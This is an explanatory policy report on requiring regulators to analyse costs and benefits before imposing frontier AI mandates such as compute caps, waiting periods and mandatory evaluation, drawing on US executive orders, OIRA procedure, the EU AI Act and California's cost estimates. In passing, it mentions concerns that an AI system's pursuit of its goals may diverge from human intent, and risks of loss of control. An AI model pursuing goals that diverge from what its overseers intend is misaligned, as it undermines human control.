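# Requiring Impact Analysis Before AI Safety Mandates Such as Compute Caps

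## What would be analysed, and before which measures?

An impact analysis is a written study of a proposed rule's probable effects and its alternatives. Many governments require agencies to complete one before adopting large rules in fields such as air pollution or vehicle safety. AI safety mandates are legal duties and limits meant to prevent serious harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Proposed mandates include caps on the computing power companies may use to train a model, compulsory safety tests, and waiting periods between one model and the next. It is an open question whether a regulator should have to complete an impact analysis before imposing any of them. The analysis takes time, and nobody has a reliable way to quantify the dangers.

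A regulator considering one of these proposals faces an awkward choice. The measure might prevent a catastrophe, or it might do nothing, because no catastrophe was coming or because developers in another country built the dangerous system anyway. It might cost a great deal in either case. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for governments to prohibit large training runs, and write that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless.

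### Compute and FLOP

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI model, though the word also refers to the chips that perform them. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. During training, a cluster of chips processes a large body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The compute used in a training run can be given as a total in FLOP, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so limits on it are usually set as a speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

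The totals are written in powers of ten, so 10²⁴ FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would take about thirty years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would take about twelve days.

Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and he accepts that this makes a compute limit imprecise. He defends the limit on practical grounds. AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and inspectors can audit how much computation they have done, whereas software crosses borders at almost no cost and anyone who has it can change it instantly.

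### Four measures, from lightest to heaviest

A reporting duty leaves developers free to build what they like, provided they tell an agency about it. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes requiring developers to report the compute behind every model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation. They would send good-faith estimates each quarter at first and later have to supply cryptographic proof. Anthropic has proposed a legislative framework that, according to the technology news site The Decoder, would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months and notify an agency of serious security incidents within 15 days.

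Mandatory evaluation is a legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, usually before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for frontier AI legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report on the essay, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework would also require each company to hire at least one independent evaluator, with no financial ties to the company, within six months of the rules taking effect.

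The cost of a testing duty depends largely on what the regulator can do about a bad result. If the regulator can only read it, the duty is little more than a requirement to run tests and report the results. Diario TI reports that in Amodei's version, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. An analyst would then need a rough estimate of how often they would do so, because one blocked model could easily cost its developer more than years of testing would.

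A waiting period forbids a particular use of a model for a fixed time. Amodei proposes one aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and Diario TI both put it at 60 to 90 days. During that time, according to Diario TI, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The company could still have trained the new model and could continue its research with older ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

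A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute that anyone may use to train or run a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines the global version as a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for any new training run. That is less than the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), according to estimates that the draft cites from an outside source. Companies had released both models before the draft appeared. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. The draft also prohibits clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

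Aguirre's caps are looser. In *How to not build AGI* he proposes 10²⁷ FLOP for the total compute behind a model's output, a thousand times the limit of Scher and colleagues, and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the speed at which a model may run. Both figures are starting points that governments could adjust. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how the limit might begin, in which the US executive branch, on national security grounds, asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the essay's counting rules, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a special purpose) must add the original model's compute to its own, and a company that trains a small model on the output of a large one must count the training of both. Without such rules, a developer could report one large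 run as several small ones.

A cap is easy to confuse with a compute threshold, which is an amount of compute above which training is still allowed but duties such as testing or reporting apply. Scher and colleagues call their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP the "Strict Threshold", although it works as a cap. Their "Monitored Threshold" of 10²² FLOP is an ordinary threshold, since training runs between the two figures need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, makes the same distinction between strict and regulated limits. Four of the eight proposals it compares give figures, and their training bans start at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. That range is so wide that an analysis of a compute cap would be close to useless unless it specified where the cap was set.

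The line between a compute threshold and a compute cap is less firm in practice. If an agency had to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP and always refused, the threshold would become a cap. Some proposals don't use compute at all. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. According to Diario TI, Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability levels without matching gains in safety than cap compute. He has not yet given values for those levels.

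### What an impact analysis contains

Some of these proposals already use the term "risk assessment", which can be confused with impact analysis. In Amodei's outline, a risk assessment is a company's study of its own model, whereas an impact analysis is a regulator's study of its own rule, which could be a rule requiring companies to assess risks. In the United States, agencies follow a guidance document called Circular A-4 when preparing impact analyses, and the White House office OIRA reviews the analyses for major federal rules.

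The best-known form of impact analysis is cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst expresses a rule's gains and losses in money where possible and compares the totals. For a compute cap, the analyst would put a dollar figure on the products and discoveries the cap would delay or prevent, and another on the reduction in the chance of disaster.

Cost-effectiveness analysis needs less, because it takes the goal as given and compares what different ways of reaching it would cost. Suppose the goal is the one Amodei named in September 2026, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the waiting period against that goal, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and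 a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the estimate is right, the waiting period would not gain a year, whatever it costs, and the regulator would have to lengthen it or combine it with something else. But this is one estimate from one model, and Amodei may also want the wait for another reason, as Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the speed limit would keep humans in the loop of AI development.

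In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how much the rule would have to reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs. The analyst does not have to estimate the actual reduction, so readers judge for themselves whether the rule is likely to achieve the required one.

Life-cycle analysis comes from environmental assessment, where analysts follow a product from raw material through manufacture and use to disposal. A life-cycle analysis of a rule would cover its effects at every stage: announcement, compliance, evasion, enforcement, and eventual revision or repeal. There seems to be no established version for AI safety rules, so an agency that wanted one would have to adapt the method itself.

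The effects of a compute cap change over time even if its number stays fixed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after adoption a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP what would have taken nine times as much at the start, so the cap would permit capabilities it originally ruled out. This is one reason their agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. Aguirre writes in *How to not build AGI* that as chips get faster, the controls would apply to smaller and smaller clusters and in time perhaps to single processors. An analysis of the first year alone would miss both the loss of protection and the growing number of people under supervision.

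### The baseline

Each of these methods needs a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. Analysts measure effects against the baseline, so a mistake in it carries over into every effect they estimate. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days, for example, is the model's date for superintelligence with the wait minus its date without the wait.

The baseline should include voluntary action by companies. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If every frontier company did the same voluntarily, only the extra delay would count as the effect of a law requiring 60 days, and the law's costs would be smaller too. On Gould and Bostock's figures, that extra delay is roughly 89 days rather than 126. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary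 steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so an analyst cannot assume they will last.

Foreign developers are harder to forecast. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. The same cap could gain months or decades, depending on who else adopts it. An American agency that assumed foreign developers would make no progress would greatly overstate the cap's benefits.

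### Why the benefits of AI count as costs

The analysis evaluates the rule, not AI, so any good from AI that the rule prevents or delays counts as a cost, and any harm from AI that it averts counts as a benefit. Newcomers often reverse the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right and a cap delayed those cures by a year, the deaths from those diseases in that year would count among the cap's costs. People who expect AI to do great good will therefore assign a high cost to restricting it, and people who fear AI will assign a high benefit, while some, like Amodei, do both.

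The analysis would count only changes from the baseline as costs or benefits. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, people keep the models they already have, so the cost lies in the models that nobody gets to train. They write that their plan forgoes beneficial AI capabilities, gives up the American lead in AI, risks leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. An agency could use that list as its cost categories and would then have to estimate the amounts.

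Some effects of a mandate would count as both harms and benefits. Amodei argues in the second part of his essay that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A rule that delays the defensive tools along with the dangerous ones could therefore reduce safety in some ways while improving it in others. A mandate could also either raise or lower the risk of authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they expect a worse concentration of power if a private company builds superintelligence first. An analyst who disagreed would count the net effect on political freedom as a harm.

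### Publishing, considering and passing

"Do the impact analysis first" can mean three different things, and people who agree on the phrase may want quite different laws.

The mildest requirement is that the agency publish an analysis. It may then adopt any rule it already had the power to adopt, even one whose costs it estimates to be greater than the benefits. The only pressure comes from critics, journalists and legislators, who can use the agency's figures against it.

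A stricter requirement is that the agency consider the analysis, taking its findings into account and giving reasons for its decision. Suppose the study found that a waiting period would provide most of the safety benefit of a compute cap at a tenth of the cost. The agency could still choose the cap, but it would have to explain why, for example by arguing that companies could evade a waiting period more easily. An unfavourable total would not stop the rule, but the agency's failure to address it might.

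The strictest requirement is a net-benefit test, under which the agency may adopt the rule only if the analysis shows that the benefits exceed the costs. If nobody can estimate how much a cap would lower the chance of catastrophe, the agency cannot show this, and the cap fails even if it would have saved many lives. If the burden of proof were instead on the rule's opponents, the same uncertainty would keep them from showing a net loss, and the cap would stand.

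The argument of Scher and colleagues could meet a duty to consider more easily than a net-benefit test. They name the downsides of their agreement and conclude that it is worth pursuing because a race to superintelligence carries greater risks. They also write that world leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, so they can hardly object to a duty to consider. A regulator who adopted their cap on that reasoning, and published it with an account of the alternatives, could plausibly claim to have met such a duty. A net-benefit test would require more than a verbal comparison, which conflicts with their case for acting under uncertainty. They hold that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they treat this as a reason to set a low limit soon.

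## What does the law already require before such a rule?

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which is still in force, would require a US federal agency to analyse a cap on training compute before imposing it. The order comes closest to a duty to consider, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks the agency's work. But the order binds only agencies. Congress can pass a cap without such an analysis, and a president can persuade companies to accept voluntary limits without one.

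### A compute cap, step by step

Before the Commerce Department could prohibit training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need a statute that allowed it to do so, and finding one may be the hardest step. Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and no single, comprehensive federal law governs the development or use of AI, according to *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. The department would therefore have to rely on a law written for another purpose. The Biden administration did this in 2023 when it used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban is harder to justify under such a law than a reporting requirement. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress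 to decide a matter of great economic and political significance, and a nationwide limit on training would very probably be such a matter.

If the department had its statute, it would next ask OIRA whether the planned rule was "significant". Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, explained the procedure to agencies new to it in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). A rule is significant if it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or may materially harm a sector of the economy, competition or jobs. A rule that raises novel legal or policy issues is also significant. OIRA reviews all significant rules, but Executive Order 12866 requires the full analysis, with quantified costs and benefits for the main alternatives, only for rules that may have either of these economic effects.

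The threshold for an economically significant rule is now $100 million, though older descriptions of the process may give a different figure. The threshold was $100 million from 1993 until April 2023, when President Biden raised it to $200 million, and President Trump restored the old figure in 2025, according to *Economically significant rules* from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094* dates the revocation of Biden's order to January 20, 2025, and Clark's guidance from that April uses $100 million.

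The $100 million threshold is low for this industry. At the price Scher and colleagues give, that sum would buy about 3,200 H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier developer uses. A cap tight enough to stop even one frontier training run would almost certainly cross the threshold. A reporting requirement alone might stay below it, though OIRA could still call it significant because it was novel.

The department would then draft the analysis. Under Clark's guidance, an agency should describe the problem, check whether existing rules helped cause it, and identify alternatives, including leaving the matter unregulated. For the cap, the alternatives would include a compute threshold with mandatory evaluation, a waiting period, and a cap set at a different level. The agency estimates the costs and benefits of each and describes in words any it cannot measure. Unless a statute requires otherwise,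 it should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits, and it may go ahead only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs.

"Justify" is a looser standard than "exceed". It would let the department argue that reducing catastrophic risk was worth an estimated several billion dollars even if it could not quantify the reduction, but OIRA would not have to agree.

OIRA's staff would circulate the draft rule and its analysis to other agencies, collect their objections and negotiate changes. Executive Order 12866 normally gives them up to 90 days. Clark describes the review as a check on whether a rule fits the president's priorities as well as the order's principles, so the staff are not neutral auditors. A president could block a compute cap at this stage despite a good analysis, or accept a weak analysis, depending on whether they wanted the cap.

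Independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could issue rules without this review until Trump signed Executive Order 14215 in February 2025. The definition Clark quotes also covers any similar agency that Congress designates as independent, so a new AI commission would have to send its rules to OIRA too, unless its founding statute said otherwise.

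After the review, the department would publish the proposed rule and take public comments, usually for about 60 days. Developers know their costs far better than the department does, but they would have a reason to exaggerate them. Safety researchers could dispute the baseline, for example by arguing that the department had assumed too much voluntary restraint. The department would have to answer the significant comments, revise the rule if necessary and send it back to OIRA. Once the department published the final rule, Congress could overturn it under the Congressional Review Act, and a rule of this size generally cannot take effect for 60 days.

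If OIRA used its full 90 days both times, these stages would add up to 300 days, not counting the time needed to write the analysis or answer the comments. The number in the rule would become outdated during that time. If compute needs fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the day the cap took effect would achieve roughly what required 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the department first sent the draft to OIRA.

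Finally, somebody would sue over the cap. Nobody can ask a court to enforce Executive Order 12866 itself, but a developer could argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that the cap was arbitrary because the department ignored an important cost or relied on a badly flawed estimate. Clark cites *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) for a general rule that federal rulemaking must consider costs as well as benefits. That reading is broad, because the justices were interpreting "appropriate and necessary" in the Clean Air Act, and they declined to hold that the agency had to put a monetary value on every advantage and disadvantage. Even on Clark's reading, the department would have to consider costs but would not have to prove a net benefit in dollars.

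### Ten rules out for one rule in

Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on January 31, 2025, adds a second test. It requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. Savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's costs. From fiscal year 2026, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that contains OIRA, also sets an annual limit on the total cost of each agency's new rules. An agency can exceed the limit only if the law requires it or the director approves in writing.

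Only costs matter under this test. If the compute cap cost $5 billion, the department would have to find $5 billion in savings, regardless of how much harm the cap prevented. Clark (2025) told agencies in March 2025, in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, that the older Executive Order 12866 remains the main order on rulemaking and that they must still weigh benefits against costs. The compute cap would therefore have to pass both tests.

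The second test might be easier to pass than it looks. Clark's March guidance allows agencies to bank repeals and savings for later years, and the OMB director can let one agency use another's. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration published a plan to eliminate 702 federal rules, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion, compared with a record $211.8 billion the year before. Those are the administration's own projections, and many of the repeals may not happen. But if even a small part of the savings materialised, the department's main difficulty would be getting the director's permission to use them.

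The order exempts rules that concern military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs functions. Clark's March guidance reads this exemption narrowly, so a compute cap would not automatically qualify. To claim the exemption, the department would need a benefit-cost analysis showing that the cap's primary direct benefit is to national or homeland security. For a rule with the force of law, OIRA and the agency must also agree that it qualifies for the "good cause" exception, which lets an agency skip public comment when seeking it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A compute cap could therefore escape the ten-for-one requirement if it were urgent enough to skip public comment, but apparently not if it were issued at the ordinary pace. For other emergencies, the guidance usually lets an agency postpone the offsets but not avoid them.

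Executive Order 14192 also directed the OMB director to revoke the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, which contains the instructions for the analysis, and reinstate the 2003 edition. A White House list of OMB memoranda dates the change to February 12, 2025. The 2003 edition discounts future effects more steeply. It also calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's annual effects reach $1 billion, which a binding cap's effects could easily do. The department would then have to estimate how likely various outcomes were, and it has very little evidence for estimating the likelihood of catastrophe.

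The system was still operating in late 2026 and still drawing complaints. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) summarises an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that OIRA should exempt tax and transfer rules because the required analysis gives little useful guidance there. Supporters of a compute cap could make a similar argument, but at present a rule gets no exemption merely because it is hard to analyse.

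### The 2020 memorandum on AI rules

One set of instructions deals specifically with AI. In November 2020 Russell Vought, who was director of OMB then and again later, sent agencies memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). He told them to assess how a planned rule would affect AI innovation and growth, and to estimate the benefits and costs of each alternative, in money where possible and also in physical units such as accidents avoided. He also told them to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. If an application lowered a risk that would otherwise exist, the rules should presumably permit it.

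He wrote that agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard and so denies society its benefits. He also preferred rules about performance to rules about design, writing that rigid technical specifications would mostly be impractical and ineffective because AI changes so quickly. A compute cap fits that preference badly because it limits an input to a model regardless of how the model behaves. Mandatory evaluation fits better because it tests that behavior.

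Vought left room for strict rules. He told agencies to decide which risks were acceptable and which carried "the possibility of unacceptable harm", and to make rules stricter where the consequences of failure were worse. An appendix warns that an AI system's pursuit of its goals may diverge from what people intended, a concern similar to the one behind many current proposals. The Commerce Department could cite both passages to defend a cap, but it would still have to show that the cap was not "unnecessarily precautionary", a phrase Vought did not define.

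Commentators at the time disagreed about the White House guidance, and some had mixed views themselves. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* describes the guidance as reasoned and nuanced, but also raises concerns about its long-term effect on AI regulation.

The memorandum is probably still in force. No title on the White House list of OMB memoranda from January 2025 to June 2026 indicates a rescission, though titles alone are weak evidence. Three of the newer memoranda cover AI that the government itself uses or buys, a subject Vought expressly left out. The memorandum also relies on the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, which is current again.

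The memorandum's scope is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use it against a compute cap. Vought wrote that it focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specialised tasks, whereas frontier AI is general-purpose by definition. OIRA could still apply the same principles to frontier models by analogy, but it has little need to, because Executive Order 12866 already requires agencies to weigh costs and benefits. The memorandum mainly adds the warning about precaution.

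### What escapes the duty

Congress could write the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP directly into a statute. The bill from Casar and Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI would take this route. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what many bills would cost the government and identifies large mandates on private companies, but it does not compare those costs with the benefits, and Congress is free to ignore its estimates. Legislation looks more likely than it did a year ago. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is not yet clear what the new majorities will do about AI, and Trump could veto their bills.

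If Congress instead told an agency to choose the number, the duty to analyse would apply again. Under Clark's March guidance, the agency would have to use the world before the statute as its baseline, and so count the costs of Congress's own decision as well as those of the details it filled in itself. If the statute also set an explicit deadline, the agency could issue the rule on time and identify the ten required repeals afterwards.

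Executive Order 12866 also exempts rules that concern military or foreign affairs functions, but its exemption is narrower than the one in Executive Order 14192. It does not mention national security in general, and it does not cover rules on the import or export of non-defence goods. A domestic compute cap justified on national security grounds could therefore be exempt from the ten-for-one requirement and still need a full cost-benefit analysis.

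The AI Diffusion Rule shows why the carve-out for exports matters. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could receive. Executive Order 12866 still applied to the rule because the order's foreign affairs exemption does not cover exports of commercial goods. But export control law let the department skip the proposal stage, so it issued an interim final rule, which had legal force from the start, and invited comments afterwards. Chip makers and foreign buyers had no chance to challenge the estimates in a published draft first. In May 2025, days before most of the requirements would have applied, the new administration announced it would rescind the rule.

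A voluntary agreement does not trigger these requirements, because no agency adopts a rule. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to adopt safety policies, risk reviews, audits and evaluations by third parties. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If the companies keep their promises, they will pay for much the same work that a law on mandatory evaluation would demand, but an agency would have to estimate the cost of those audits before requiring them.

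The scheme for testing models before release is a harder case. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The request is formally voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that the administration has not published the framework behind it. If companies feel unable to refuse, the scheme works much like mandatory evaluation with a short waiting period and has similar costs.

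One could argue that OIRA should review such a framework anyway. Under Clark's April guidance, a "regulatory action" includes guidance documents, wherever an agency publishes them, if they set out a general policy meant to change how regulated companies behave. Whether the framework qualifies would depend largely on which agency wrote it, how general it is and whether it concerns a military function. Outsiders cannot settle these questions without seeing the text.

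### Justification without cost-benefit analysis

Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) sets a different kind of test. Government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to fulfil a compelling government interest. The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply when a government limits a fundamental right.

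This standard requires the government to justify its rule but not to weigh costs against benefits, so a rule can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a state compute cap would cost $1 billion and prevent $10 billion in expected harm, but mandatory evaluation would prevent nearly as much while restricting far fewer people. The cap would pass a net-benefit test but could well fail in Montana, because the state had a narrower way to reach its goal. Now suppose a cap was the only way to prevent a particular disaster, but the disaster was so unlikely that the cap's cost exceeded its expected benefit. The cap would fail the net-benefit test, but a Montana court might uphold it.

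The word "demonstrably" may matter most for AI safety. A state that feared an unprecedented catastrophe could show that the danger was plausible, but it might struggle to demonstrate that a cap was necessary to prevent it. Deep uncertainty would make the restriction harder to justify, much as it does under a strict net-benefit test.

Montana's law does not bind the federal government, however, and a valid federal cap would override it. The state's legislators could also amend it by passing an ordinary law. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, has adopted a version of the law, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding a right to compute to their state's constitution.

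### The European Union and Australia

The European Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with its major proposals, and did so with the AI Act in April 2021. The assessment compared options ranging from voluntary labelling to requirements for every AI system, and favoured binding rules for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, rejected the first draft in December 2020 and accepted a revised one the following March. Its review is comparable to OIRA's, although the board judges the assessment and does not decide whether the law is desirable.

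That study barely covers frontier AI. The Commission's proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared. The final Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. This part of the Act most resembles the American proposals because it combines a compute threshold with mandatory evaluation, but it had no impact assessment of its own. Under a 2016 agreement, the Parliament and the governments assess the impact of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it "appropriate and necessary".

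The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment when it proposed loosening the Act either. Its Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, set later dates for the duties on high-risk systems. The Commission supplied a shorter staff document instead, saying the changes were targeted. The objection that the model duties should have had their own study applies here too, because a delay saves companies money but also leaves people without the protection that the 2021 assessment counted as a benefit.

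In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, risk management and human oversight. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in its interim report on data and digital technology that the government pause this work until it had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. The Commission considered AI-specific rules a last resort, for harms that existing law could not address even if amended. The government's National AI Plan, published that December, relied on existing law and left out the mandatory guardrails.

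Under the Australian advice, a regulator looks for gaps in existing law, which is less demanding than a cost-benefit analysis because it doesn't require estimating what a catastrophe would cost. Executive Order 12866 contains a similar step, and Vought told agencies to begin by examining existing rules. For an AI system that discriminates in hiring or gives dangerous medical advice, the review might well find a law that already applies. The review for a compute cap would probably be short, since consumer and workplace laws punish many harms after they happen but do not limit how large a model a company may train. The regulator would still have to decide whether a limit was worth its cost.

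## What would the measures cost, from adoption to repeal?

Official estimates of the cost of AI rules have mostly covered the hours companies spend on compliance. Those hours would probably be a small part of the total cost of a compute cap. A cap would also change behaviour before it took effect, delay products that people would have used, push some work abroad or into hiding, and require inspectors. It would become less effective as algorithms and chips improved. An agency could measure some of these effects but would have to model or guess the rest.

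### Anticipation

Announcing a compute cap in advance could both speed up the training the cap is meant to prevent and reduce investment. If the Commerce Department announced that a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would take effect in a year, and the cap applied only to new training, developers would have a reason to start their largest runs early. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that states expecting a global ban might likewise stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capacity. Investors, however, might cancel data centres.

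An analyst could measure much of this by tracking chip orders, construction permits and requests for grid connections, and by comparing chip makers' share prices just before and after the announcement. The price change would reflect both what investors expected the cap to cost those companies and how likely they thought the cap was to survive. Companies had four months to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule, and much of what they spent preparing was probably wasted when the new administration dropped it.

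### Compliance: California's estimate

The most detailed official estimate comes from California, where the privacy agency wanted companies to assess the risks of processing personal data, let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and undergo cybersecurity audits. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) prepared the estimate for the agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*.

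They multiplied hours by wages by the number of companies. After talking to people in the industry, they put the extra work for a risk assessment at 120 hours. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40, or $6,768 per company. They did not know how many of the 52,326 companies covered by the state's privacy law would need an assessment, so they calculated the total for a quarter, half and all of them. Their first-year estimate, $207 million, is the average of those three totals.

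For automated decisions, they assumed that a software developer paid $91.14 an hour would work four to six hours a day for 60 days, and the same averaging gave a first-year cost of $835 million. Each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much. With the audits and some updates to older rules, the package would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years.

The 120 hours cover only the work the new rule added. A complete risk assessment typically takes several employees months, but Behnke and colleagues attributed most of that work to existing law. A more drastic provision barred companies from processing data when the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits, which could cost them revenue. The economists counted that lost revenue as zero because existing law already prohibits unfair practices and they assumed every company obeyed it. An agency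 analysing a compute cap could not do the same, because no existing law prohibits large training runs. It would have to count in full the uses of AI that people gave up.

The economists then put the direct costs into a model of the state's economy, in which $3.5 billion in compliance costs led to a $31 billion fall in investment and 98,000 fewer jobs in the first year, followed by large gains as cybercrime declined. The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviews these assessments, broadly accepted the method but asked the agency to explain why investment would end up nearly 36% higher by 2036. Comments published by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the direct costs included only wages and contractor payments and left out how businesses and consumers would respond to the rules. Both criticisms concern behaviour, which is much harder to estimate than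 paperwork costs and would matter far more for a compute cap.

The estimate also depended on how the rules were drafted. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes how the agency narrowed them. For example, the agency dropped the requirement to assess the risks of profiling people for behavioural advertising, and it limited the automated-decision rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The estimated ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The agency reports that the rules took effect on January 1, 2026.

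The estimated benefits rose as the rules narrowed. The first assessment's yearly average implied about $186 billion over ten years for the broader version, while IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* puts the narrower version's benefits at $282 billion over ten years, mostly from reduced crime. It isn't obvious why narrower rules would prevent more crime.

### Compliance: the Commerce Department's estimate

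The Commerce Department's estimate is much shorter, but it concerns frontier AI directly. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have made companies report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, and answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It did not convert the hours into dollars or explain how it calculated them. At the wage Behnke and colleagues used for lawyers, they would cost about $500,000 a year. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

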